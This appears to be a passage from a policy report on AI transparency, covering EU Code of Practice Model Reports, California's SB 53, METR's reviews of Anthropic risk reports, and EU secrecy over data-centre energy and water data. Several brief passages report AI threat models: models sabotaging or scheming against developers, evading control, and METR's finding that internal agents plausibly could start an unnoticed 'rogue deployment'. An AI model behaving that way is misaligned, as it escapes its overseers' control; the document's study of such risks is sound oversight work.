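| Part of the Model Report | What the company must give the AI Office | What a public summary must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the model (7.1) | Its architecture, training, capabilities, versions and expected uses, the principles it should follow, and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user writes anything) | Nothing |
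| Reasons for release (7.2) | Why the remaining risk is acceptable, what would make that judgement invalid, and how the company decided | Nothing |
| Risk assessment (7.3) | Risk estimates, assumptions, all relevant test results, and at least five random samples from each relevant test | A high-level description of the results |
| Safeguards and security (7.3) | Every measure against misuse and theft, with the limitations of the safeguards | A high-level description |
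| Plans for the next six months (7.3) | How the company intends to develop the model further, and how later versions may differ | Nothing |
| External reports (7.4) | Available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, or a justification for using no outside evaluator | Nothing |
| Wider changes in risk (7.5) | Advances that change the risk from AI models generally, such as a much more efficient architecture | Nothing |

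The section on reasons for release is probably the most useful part for an outside critic. The company must explain what safety margin it used and describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its argument would fail. For example, it might argue that a model is safe because users cannot connect it to laboratory equipment. A reader who knew of a product that connects them could show that the argument no longer holds.

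The company's test results must include two estimates of risk, one for the finished product with its safeguards on and one for the model after testers have done everything they can to bring out its full capabilities. Comparing the two shows how much the company's case depends on its safeguards. If the model would be very dangerous without them, someone who gets around them can do much more harm.

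The five random samples let the AI Office see what the model did in a test, not just its score. Random selection prevents a company from choosing flattering examples, but if a model behaved dangerously in 2% of the runs, five samples would include such a run only about 10% of the time (1 − 0.98^5). The Office would need about 150 samples for a 95% chance of seeing one. It may ask for a "sufficiently large number" of additional samples, which makes the low minimum less of a problem for the Office, but the public cannot ask for any.

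The company has to include outside evaluators' reports only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. The evaluators should also keep control over publishing their findings, so some of the evidence in a Model Report may become public even if the company publishes nothing. Small and medium-sized companies may reduce the detail in their reports to match their capacity.

### When the AI Office receives it

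The deadline for the report was contentious. In December 2024, Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues' *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* made the report due when the company places the model on the market. According to an explanatory note, this wording was chosen because providers were concerned that an earlier deadline might imply they needed approval. The draft still encouraged companies to send the report two weeks before launch, but the third draft dropped that suggestion.

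Measure 7.7 of the final Code keeps the launch-day deadline but adds a grace period of 15 business days for companies that first send an interim report. It still requires companies to send the AI Office an unredacted report, but now allows redactions required by "national security laws to which Signatories are subject". The measure does not limit these to European laws, so American law could require an American company to withhold part of its report from the AI Office.

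Companies must update a Model Report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for accepting the risk, such as a serious incident or a new ability to use outside tools. If a company deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before making the change available. It must normally give the AI Office the updated report within five business days of approving it internally. It must also give the Office an update on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. A critic who obtained a Model Report through a slow access request might therefore be reading an old version.

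### Measure 10.2, clause by clause

A single paragraph near the end of the chapter covers the public summary. It begins with the condition "If and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". "If" concerns whether a company has to publish, and "insofar as" concerns how much. Either assessment or mitigation is a sufficient purpose, so a summary that helps outsiders assess a risk can be necessary even if it doesn't directly reduce that risk.

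When the condition is met, signatories "will publish" a summarised version of the Framework and the Model Report, and of any updates. The chapter also uses "will" for the duty to send the full report to the AI Office. A signatory therefore cannot withhold a necessary summary because publication would be embarrassing or because its competitors have published nothing.

Commentators can easily overstate the duty as well. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* says that companies "must publish" the summaries, but that passage does not mention the condition.

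The measure requires the summary of a Model Report to describe, at a high level, the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards. A summary that reported a moderate cyberattack risk and listed three kinds of safeguard could meet this minimum without explaining why the company considered the risk acceptable. The measure sets no minimum contents for the Framework and no publication deadline for either document.

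A company may remove material from the summary to protect "sensitive commercial information" or to keep its safety and security measures effective, for instance by leaving out the exact rules of a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents. The measure does not require the company to weigh removals against the public interest, mark them or give reasons for them. Under the EFSA rules of 2019, by contrast, a pesticide company has to justify each item it removes, and an authority decides whether to accept the claim.

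The last part of Measure 10.2 exempts "similarly safe or safer models". The third draft used a version of this idea to decide which models needed no outside assessment before launch. Under that draft, a company had to compare its model with one already on the market that had no known material safety flaws. The new model could not score higher on tests of dangerous capabilities, raise new risk scenarios, or have additional capabilities or kinds of input and output. The company also could have no other reason to think its model was riskier.

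Such an exemption is reasonable for a slightly cheaper version of an older model, because a second summary might tell readers little new. But outsiders may be unable to check whether a company has used the exemption correctly. The company has to justify the comparison in its Model Report, so its reasons for not publishing a summary may appear only in that unpublished document.

A company can still publish the full report, because the AI Act's confidentiality rule binds the authorities that receive it, not the company.

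### How the duty to publish changed

The second draft had no necessity condition. It required signatories to publish their Frameworks and Model Reports "or similar documents", such as the system cards that developers often release with a model. It allowed redactions but limited what signatories could remove.

| | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
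| When must a company publish? | Always | Where necessary to enable the assessment and mitigation of systemic risk | If and insofar as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk |
| What must it publish? | The Framework and the Model Report, or similar documents | The Framework, and the Model Report or a document that summarises it | Summarised versions of both |
| Must a summary give the reasons for release? | Not specified | Yes | No |
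| When may it remove sensitive commercial information? | If the disclosure would be disproportionate to the benefit to society | Under the same test | Whenever removal protects the information |
| Is there a deadline? | Five days after release for the Model Report, as a suggested target | No fixed number of days | None |

In a note to the second draft, the chairs explained that providers had called publishing Model Reports too burdensome and had objected that it went beyond the AI Act. In response, the chairs allowed providers to redact commercial information where the benefit to society was minimal, and to publish a system card instead of a shortened Model Report.

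For the third draft, the chairs introduced the necessity condition "to better align with the AI Act". They did not say who had asked for it, and they acknowledged that publishing such documents was already common practice in the industry. The industry paper on the second draft had called for closer alignment with the Act in general but did not discuss the commitment on public transparency. Developers therefore clearly asked for the changes in the second draft, and they probably also influenced the necessity condition, though this is not proven.

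The reason for the final changes is harder to establish because the finished chapter has no notes comparing it with the third draft. In their statement, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs mention feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts, as well as "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", but they do not explain why they changed Measure 10.2.

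Alignment with the Act explains the necessity condition fairly well. Article 55 requires companies to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but not to inform the public. Companies use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, so the chairs could most easily justify publication as a way of assessing or mitigating risk. A general right to know would have needed another legal basis.

That explanation does not work as well for the removal of the proportionality test. The test, which appeared in the second and third drafts, was the closest the Code came to the public-interest test in environmental law. A company could not remove a commercially sensitive fact if publishing it would do enough good. The final wording lets a company remove such a fact even after concluding that some publication is necessary to reduce a large-scale risk. Article 55 does not seem to require that result.

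The third draft also said that publication was meant to improve public knowledge of a model's risks, make society more resilient and help detect harm earlier. Without these stated purposes, a company can more easily argue that only its own staff and the AI Office need the information.

### Who decides what is necessary?

Measure 10.2 does not specify who decides whether a summary is necessary, and the chapter's glossary defines "appropriate" but not "necessary". In practice the company decides first, because it would publish the summary. It does not have to tell the AI Office if it decides against publication. The Office can disagree, since it receives the full report and supervises signatories' compliance with the Code. An outsider has no procedure for challenging the company's decision and would have to persuade the Office to act.

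Recital (i) gives the Office some basis for disagreeing with a company. It requires the chapter to be interpreted in a way that serves the assessment and mitigation of systemic risk, and it makes the chapter subject to the Office's guidance.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, gives a detailed interpretation of another part of the chapter, Commitment 8, on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. It covers only the three measures of that commitment, so it does not settle the meaning of "necessary" in Measure 10.2. But its method would be useful there too. It considers the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text, the purpose of each rule and general principles of EU law such as proportionality and *effet utile* (the principle that a rule should have a practical effect).

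A company could make a strong argument that publication is not "necessary", since the word ordinarily means more than "useful". It could say that its own experts have already assessed the risk, that the AI Office has the full report, and that public comments would add little. The drafting history supports this argument, because the chairs replaced a general duty to publish with a conditional one.

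But that argument would apply to almost every model, so accepting it would leave Measure 10.2 with hardly any practical effect. The exemption for similarly safe or safer models would also be nearly pointless, because there would be almost nothing to exempt them from. The exemption therefore suggests that the chairs expected publication to be necessary for at least some models that go beyond those already on the market.

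A more plausible reading is that publication is necessary when people outside the company and the AI Office need the information to test the risk assessment or protect themselves. If a new model is much better at finding flaws in the software that runs water systems, for example, the operators of those systems need to know so that they can prioritise repairs, but they do not need the model's system prompt or training method. The words "insofar as" fit this reading well, because they would require the company to publish what the operators need and let it keep the rest private.

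## What AI companies have published, 2025 to 2026

By early December 2026, no signatory of the Code of Practice appeared to have published anything it presented as a public summary under Measure 10.2. OpenAI may have come closest. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reported on 31 July that the company had outlined how its safety, security and transparency work fits the Code, but this general outline does not replace a summary of one model's risks and safeguards.

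Companies that have not published summaries may still be complying with the Code. A company may have decided that publication was not necessary for any of its models, or it may think that its existing publications already meet the measure's requirements, since a summary does not need a particular title. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

People can still read a good deal about the leading models in documents that companies once released voluntarily and that California law now partly requires.

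### System cards, risk reports and Frameworks

A system card accompanies a new model and describes the company's testing and the safeguards it added. Anthropic has also published risk reports since 2025, in which it argues that the danger from its models is acceptably low. These reports are the closest public equivalent to the reasons for release in a Model Report.

Safety frameworks are now common too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Mistral signed the whole Code, but the Index, which uses evidence collected until 3 June 2026, still urges it to publish a full safety framework. Mistral may have sent one to the AI Office without publishing it.

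The table compares the three companies with the best grades in the Index. The assessments of their testing and Frameworks are the Institute's.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it expresses risk | Phrases such as "very low" in its risk reports | "High" and "Critical" levels of capability | "Critical capability levels" |
| Testing | Solid tests of whether models can do AI research or scheme against their developers | A comparatively broad set of tests | Same overall grade for risk assessment, but no particular strength singled out |
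| Safeguards and monitoring | Classifiers that screen for dangerous requests and answers | Regular reports on malicious uses it has disrupted | Strong watermarks on AI-generated content, and commitments to monitor its models |
| Main weakness of the Framework | Thresholds in words, not numbers | Leaders can override the company's safety advisory group | Unclear who can stop a release without the executives' agreement |

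Readers cannot tell from these risk ratings which company is accepting more risk. When Anthropic calls a risk "very low", it is judging the danger of a catastrophe after taking everything into account. OpenAI's "High" describes what a model could do, before the company decides whether its safeguards are sufficient.

*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) objects that developers make important decisions about what "safe" means, which test settles a question and when to stop testing, but do not have to disclose them as decisions. It proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without prescribing them. The objection applies more strongly to disclosure to the public than to the AI Office, since the Code requires signatories to explain to the Office why they accept the remaining risk.

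### What outside reviewers saw

Anthropic has let an outside group, METR, read fuller versions of its risk reports and publish an opinion on them. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests the most capable AI models. The first report METR reviewed was a pilot in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning that a model acting on its own might contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts with METR for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

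The next sabotage report concerned Claude Opus 4.6. In its March review, METR (2026) said it had received five passages missing from the public version, seen a draft of an internal Anthropic review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

Such access can expose weak evidence behind a correct conclusion. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey of how its staff used its models. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and thought the survey showed little about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were not detailed enough and people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one, and its argument overlooked the possibility that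 AI could greatly speed up research long before fully automating it.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of the model, and would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. It expected Anthropic to revise the public version. The review served much the same purpose as a resident's objection to the wind data in an EIA report, but it came after the model's release, and Anthropic had chosen to give METR access.

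Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions in the February report, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including the survey, internal tests and monitoring for signs that research was accelerating. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out. Readers may therefore be unable to check a report's conclusion even when no passages have been redacted.

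METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 had more limited cuts. METR's Lucas Sato listed them in an online comment: some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, context about an interim report to OpenAI, and details of an "assurance checklist" of statements about the model that METR had asked OpenAI to confirm. He said that none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions. Readers could not check this, but they knew what kind of material was missing. METR (2025) also covers a pre-release risk assessment of a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

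Public documents contain the least information about models that a company uses internally but has not released. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an investigation for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run autonomously without people knowing. The public might not have learned of that danger from a system card for a released model.

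All this outside testing depends on the developer's consent. In September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) made some of this publication compulsory. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Readers in Europe can also download whatever an American company publishes to comply with it.

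The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold. Unlike the AI Act, it does not let a regulator designate a model below the threshold, so it could miss a powerful model trained very efficiently. The heaviest duties apply to developers of covered models if the developer's annual revenue is above $500 million.

These large developers must publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk, and review it at least once a year. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of several listed dangers, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

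SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new covered model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report if it contains the required information. SB 53 has no equivalent of the Code's condition "if and insofar as necessary", but it requires only summaries of the risk assessments.

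Under SB 53, a company may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. If a company removes its account of how it prevents model theft, for example, readers should at least learn that a passage about security is missing and why. Measure 10.2 does not require companies to describe or justify their redactions.

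The Californian rule is still weaker than the EU's rule for pesticide studies, because no authority has to approve the redactions and the company does not have to weigh them against the public interest. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but readers have no procedure for requesting a redacted passage. Large developers must also send summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally to a state office, and these summaries are exempt from California's public records law.

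In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order could not repeal California's SB 53, because only the courts, Congress or the state itself can undo a state law.

### What transparency scores measure

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. It used public documents and a questionnaire, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai completed. Seven experts then graded each company in each area, and the Institute published the averages but not the individual grades.

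The table sets three of the areas beside each company's position on the Code.

| Company | Signed the Code? | Information sharing | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B+ | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | B- | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, as Google | B- | C | C+ |
| Meta | No | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | No | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D | D- | F |
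| xAI | Safety and security chapter only | D | D | D- |
| DeepSeek | No | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | Yes | D- | F | F |

Signing the Code is clearly no guarantee of openness. Meta refused to sign and still did better than Mistral in all three areas.

The information-sharing grade covers more than disclosure. Its ten indicators include whether a company publishes its system prompts, reports serious incidents and has signed the Code. They also include how it engages with AI regulation, whether it answered the Institute's questionnaire and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the Institute organised. A company could therefore raise its grade without publishing anything more about a model's risks. None of the indicators measures how much of a Model Report the public can read.

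*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which researchers at Stanford and other universities published that December, is narrower and more detailed. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, worth one point each, covering topics such as training data, computing power, risks and how people use the models. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The fall partly reflects changes to the indicators and the addition of new companies, so it does not mean that every company became more secretive. The transparency that the index measures is not specifically about dangerous models. IBM, for example, does not make the most capable ones.

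Both indexes mostly measure what companies disclose publicly, so they cannot assess reports that stay in the AI Office's files. A company might score poorly because it published little, even though it sent the Office an excellent Model Report, while another might score well for a long system card that left out its most worrying result. Only someone who has seen both the public and private evidence can detect such mismatches.

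### The METR redactions

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free use of its models. The data covered the training of new models, the computing power used for it, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one.

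METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and to say whether its findings depended significantly on that material. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

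METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

Its main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported more simply that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

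Readers can examine one important part of the argument, which uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many tests. METR estimated that this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The difference might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. The published figures therefore support some acceleration much better than a factor of two.

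In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the report, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that an Anthropic system card had put the acceleration at about 1.7, and that adding recent unreleased models raised it to about 1.9. He also regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which matters for judging whether the acceleration will continue. Readers can see that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but not how it reached that view.

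METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. A third opinion would have been especially useful given that uncertainty, but nobody outside the two organisations could offer one.

On the same day, METR published a review of Anthropic's August risk report, based on both the public version and a private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two versions differed. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested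 that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The difference is small, but it affected how close Anthropic seemed to be to a limit in its own safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the policy's early-warning threshold. A reader of the public version would have been more confident than Anthropic was that the acceleration had not reached a factor of two.

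On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about the redacted report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland replied on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). She wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. She called the material highly commercially sensitive and repeated that it could accelerate other developers. She accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

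Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter with the same title. He accepted the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that this did not prevent Anthropic from showing it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

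## Energy data and the reach of Aarhus rights into AI, 2024 to 2026

Byrne was asking a company for help, whereas someone who asks a public authority for environmental information has a right to it under the Aarhus Convention, subject to exceptions. Some information about AI is plainly environmental. AI models run in data centres, which use a great deal of electricity and water, and public authorities hold figures for individual sites. Since 2024, an EU regulation has required those authorities to keep the figures secret.

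### The confidentiality clause

The EU revised its Energy Efficiency Directive in 2023 to make operators of large data centres report their energy and water use. Article 12 requires governments to have operators publish the main figures, except for anything that trade secret or confidentiality law protects. It also creates a European database, which the public can see only in aggregated form.

The Commission wrote the detailed rules in Delegated Regulation 2024/1364 of 14 March 2024. A delegated regulation fills in the details of a law that the Parliament and the Council have already passed. Landmark Chambers explains that this one applies to data centres whose computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. The Commission sees every site's figures, each government sees those for its own territory, and the public sees totals for each country and for the EU.

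Article 5(5) also requires the Commission and governments to keep all information on individual data centres confidential, and classifies it in advance as commercially sensitive under both the access-to-documents regulation and the directive on environmental information. If a resident asks how much water a neighbouring data centre used last year, officials must refuse without considering the merits of her request.

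Schmidt and Joyner (2026), of the cross-border journalism team Investigate Europe, traced the confidentiality clause to industry in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*. The Commission's draft of December 2023 said only that the data should be published in aggregated form. Early in 2024, Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, each proposed the same new article making all information on individual sites confidential. The final text included it almost word for word. The Commission rejected other changes they had suggested, according to Landmark Chambers.

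Microsoft told the Commission that it was worried about access requests from competitors and campaign groups. It argued that electricity use and data traffic rise with demand, so rivals would learn from a site's figures where the market was growing and where to invest. Its security argument was mostly about traffic. It said attackers would learn from a site's total bandwidth how much traffic they needed to knock it offline, and from detailed traffic records whether an attack was working. Electricity figures could also help them guess which sites were strategically important, including discreet ones that hold government data.

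These are good reasons for withholding some of the figures. Bandwidth could help an attacker but matters little to neighbours. Annual water use interests neighbours far more, and Microsoft does not mention it in its stated reasons. Annual electricity use is harder to classify because neighbours and rivals can both use the figure. Article 5(5) treats all three the same way. It also cites only the commercial interests of owners and operators, so the Commission did not rely on the security exception.

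### Is the clause lawful?

Landmark Chambers thinks the energy figures are almost certainly environmental information, because the Convention's definition includes energy among the factors that can affect the environment. If so, Article 5(5) is very hard to reconcile with the rule that authorities must weigh each request individually. The Court of Justice applied that rule to Dutch pesticide files, and the Compliance Committee applied it to Slovakia's list of nuclear secrets.

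Ten legal scholars told journalists at Investigate Europe that the clause could violate EU transparency rules. Jerzy Jendrośka, who spent 19 years on the body that oversees the Convention, could not recall a comparable case in two decades. Luc Lavrysen, a former president of Belgium's Constitutional Court, called the clause a clear violation. Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam objected to the "sweeping presumption of confidentiality" and wanted authorities to decide case by case what deserves protection. No court has yet ruled on the clause.

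The Commission declined to defend the clause on the record, but told the journalists that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. An official added anonymously that the Commission had received many comments on confidentiality and had adopted a text that reflected them. The Parliament and the Council had decided that the database should show the public only aggregated data, which supports the Commission's position on publication. But answering a request for data is a separate matter from publishing it unprompted. The directive did not exempt the data from requests, and a delegated regulation cannot change the EU's general laws on access.

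According to Schmidt and Joyner's sources, the Commission's internal reason for secrecy was that operators might stop reporting if each site's figures were public. Yet only 36% of eligible data centres, about 770 sites, had reported by April 2026, and the Commission considered only 80% of the reported data accurate and reliable. Secrecy has not been enough to make most operators report. Even fewer might report without it, but reporting is a legal duty that governments could enforce.

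The gaps also make the public totals less useful. Stanciuc (2026), in *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres’ energy and water use*, reports the Commission's figures for 2025 as 20.7 terawatt-hours of electricity, about as much as Croatia uses, and more than 8 million cubic metres of water. With so many sites missing, the real totals could be much higher. A year-on-year rise may only mean that more operators have reported.

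Early in 2025 a senior Commission official emailed national authorities, reminding them that they were "obliged to keep confidential" every figure for an individual data centre. Thirty-five members of the European Parliament cited this email in a letter to the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, on 19 May 2026. *MEPs demand Commission scrap 'unlawful' secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026) reports that the members asked her to delete the confidentiality clause, "Microsoft's amendment". The Commission was already revising the rules and had signalled that it would keep the clause largely intact.

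Commercial interests cannot justify withholding the figures if they count as information on emissions. Waste heat figures probably count, because the heat leaves the site in normal operation. Electricity figures are more doubtful. Generating the electricity usually causes emissions at a power station elsewhere, in amounts that depend on the fuel, and the Court of Justice held in 2016 that a mere link to emissions is not enough. But the Court also included information that people need to check an authority's assessment of emissions, and checking a data centre's carbon footprint requires knowing how much electricity it uses.

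### Ratings instead of quantities

In *EU tells Big Tech*, Stan (2026) reported in June that a dispute over nuclear power had delayed the planned sustainability label. The European Commission did not publish the revised rules, the *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), until 21 September. From summer 2027, according to Stanciuc, the label will grade data centres from A to G on energy efficiency, water use and clean power.

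The label will give people information about individual sites, which the 2024 rules did not. *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026), by the Dutch non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports, objects that the label will provide efficiency ratios instead of the actual quantities.

One common ratio of this kind, power usage effectiveness, divides a site's total electricity use by the amount that reaches its computing equipment. If one data centre supplies its computers with 10 megawatts and another supplies 100, and each uses an extra 20% for cooling and other purposes, both have a ratio of 1.2. But over a year the smaller site uses about 105 gigawatt-hours and the larger one about 1,050. A customer choosing between them may want the ratio, but assessing whether a town's grid can supply either site requires knowing how much electricity it uses.

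The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology lobby group, has also criticised the rating scheme in *EU’s First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (Peters, 2026). Geography is a fair concern, since a data centre in Seville needs more cooling than one in northern Sweden. But ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026) describes the scheme as a way to compare data centres in the same region, which should reduce the problem.

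Under the Energy Efficiency Directive, the Parliament has two months to object to a delegated regulation after the Commission notifies it, and no objection had come to light by early December. The Parliament can block a delegated regulation but cannot amend it, so members who wanted actual quantities could have blocked the label but not replaced it with the figures.

The Commission is also consulting the public until 14 December on minimum performance standards for data centres, and plans to propose a law in the second quarter of 2027. Lighthouse Reports says the confidential indicators will be used to set those standards. If so, officials will be able to test a proposed standard against data from individual sites, while the public will have to comment on it using national totals.

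### The complaint to the Compliance Committee

Lighthouse Reports' *Data Centre Silence* (2026) describes the requests the organisation made before it complained. Its reporters asked in all 27 member states for everything that operators report under the directive, including total energy consumption, drinking-water use, the amount and temperature of reused waste heat, and the refrigerants in the cooling equipment. They also asked the Commission for a sample of the full dataset, and they say their requests met a "wall of silence".

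In late September 2026 the newsroom complained to the Compliance Committee that the Commission had breached all three Aarhus rights, both in making law and in applying it. The newsroom also argues that the choice of ratios over quantities has no technical basis and favours the industry.

The claim about access to information looks strongest, because Article 5(5) leaves officials nothing to weigh. The claim about participation depends on how people use the figures. Many of the largest data centres need an environmental impact assessment, so a resident may be able to read a forecast of a site's water use before construction but be refused the actual figure once the site is running. She also could not use the record of an operator's existing sites to challenge its forecast for a new one. The Commission's December 2025 proposal on environmental assessments would also cap public consultation at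 90 days. Schmidt and Joyner found that Microsoft had asked an EU official for capped deadlines less than two months earlier.

The Committee was due to decide in November whether the complaint was admissible, according to Stanciuc, but no decision had come to light by early December. Admitting the complaint would only mean that the Committee will examine it. In the Slovak nuclear case, which has a 2013 case number, the Committee adopted its findings in June 2017. On a similar timetable, Lighthouse Reports would get an answer only after the label had been in use for several years.

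### The energy figure for a model

A data centre's electricity use does not show how much went into a particular AI model, because one site may run many models and a company may train a model at several sites. Annex XI of the AI Act separately requires a model's technical documentation to include the model's known or estimated energy consumption. *Energy and resource efficiency*, a guide by the German network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains that a provider that does not know the figure can estimate it from the computing resources it used.

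One multiplication gives an estimate of the energy used to train a model. Suppose a company trains a model on 20,000 chips for 90 days, each chip draws an average of one kilowatt, and the data centre adds 20% for cooling and other overheads. Training then uses 20,000 × 1 kW × 2,160 hours × 1.2, or about 52 gigawatt-hours. Companies have a commercial reason to keep this figure secret, because a rival could work backwards from it to estimate how much computing power they had used.

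The public does not receive the figure for a model's energy use. It is part of the technical documentation, not the Model Report, and providers give that documentation to the AI Office and national authorities only on request. Article 78 then makes it confidential. The version of the documentation for companies that build on the model does not have to include energy use. The AI Office might not have the figure unless it has asked for it, and the right to environmental information does not cover a figure that no authority holds.

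Kroet reported in November 2024 that Irina Orssich, the Commission's head of AI policy, had said "it was hardly possible to measure" AI's energy use in a legally workable way when the AI Act was being negotiated. The Commission has since paid for a study on the problem. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* describes a consultation for that study, which covers both training and everyday use and could lead to an energy and emissions label for AI.

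### The Ombudsman's inquiry

The Code of Practice sets out the Annex XI duty as a form, with entries for the energy used in training and running the model. The Green Software Foundation points out a large exemption, which a provider can claim if it lacks "critical information" from the company that supplied its computing power or hardware.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who had followed the Act throughout the legislative process, called this a loophole within weeks of the Code's publication. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU lawmaker slams AI Act’s code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'*, reported that he wanted the Commission to fix it when it assessed whether the Code was adequate. The Commission replied that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate, and could not amend parts of it. Lagodinsky then complained to the European Ombudsman. He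 argued that the exemption contradicted the binding text of the Act and made the duty unenforceable, according to Bertuzzi's (2025) summary in *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application*.

His argument is convincing on the text. The Act already lets a company that does not know its energy use estimate it from computing resources. A company that rents its chips may not know how much energy the data centre uses for cooling, but it knows roughly how many chips it rented and for how long. It could assume a typical overhead and state that assumption. The exemption is easier to defend if it covers only companies that cannot make even a rough estimate, and very few developers of the largest models should be in that position.

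Lagodinsky also suggested that the Commission approve the Code through an implementing act, which would give it "general validity" across the EU. The Code would then apply more uniformly, but approving it unchanged would give the exemption the same status.
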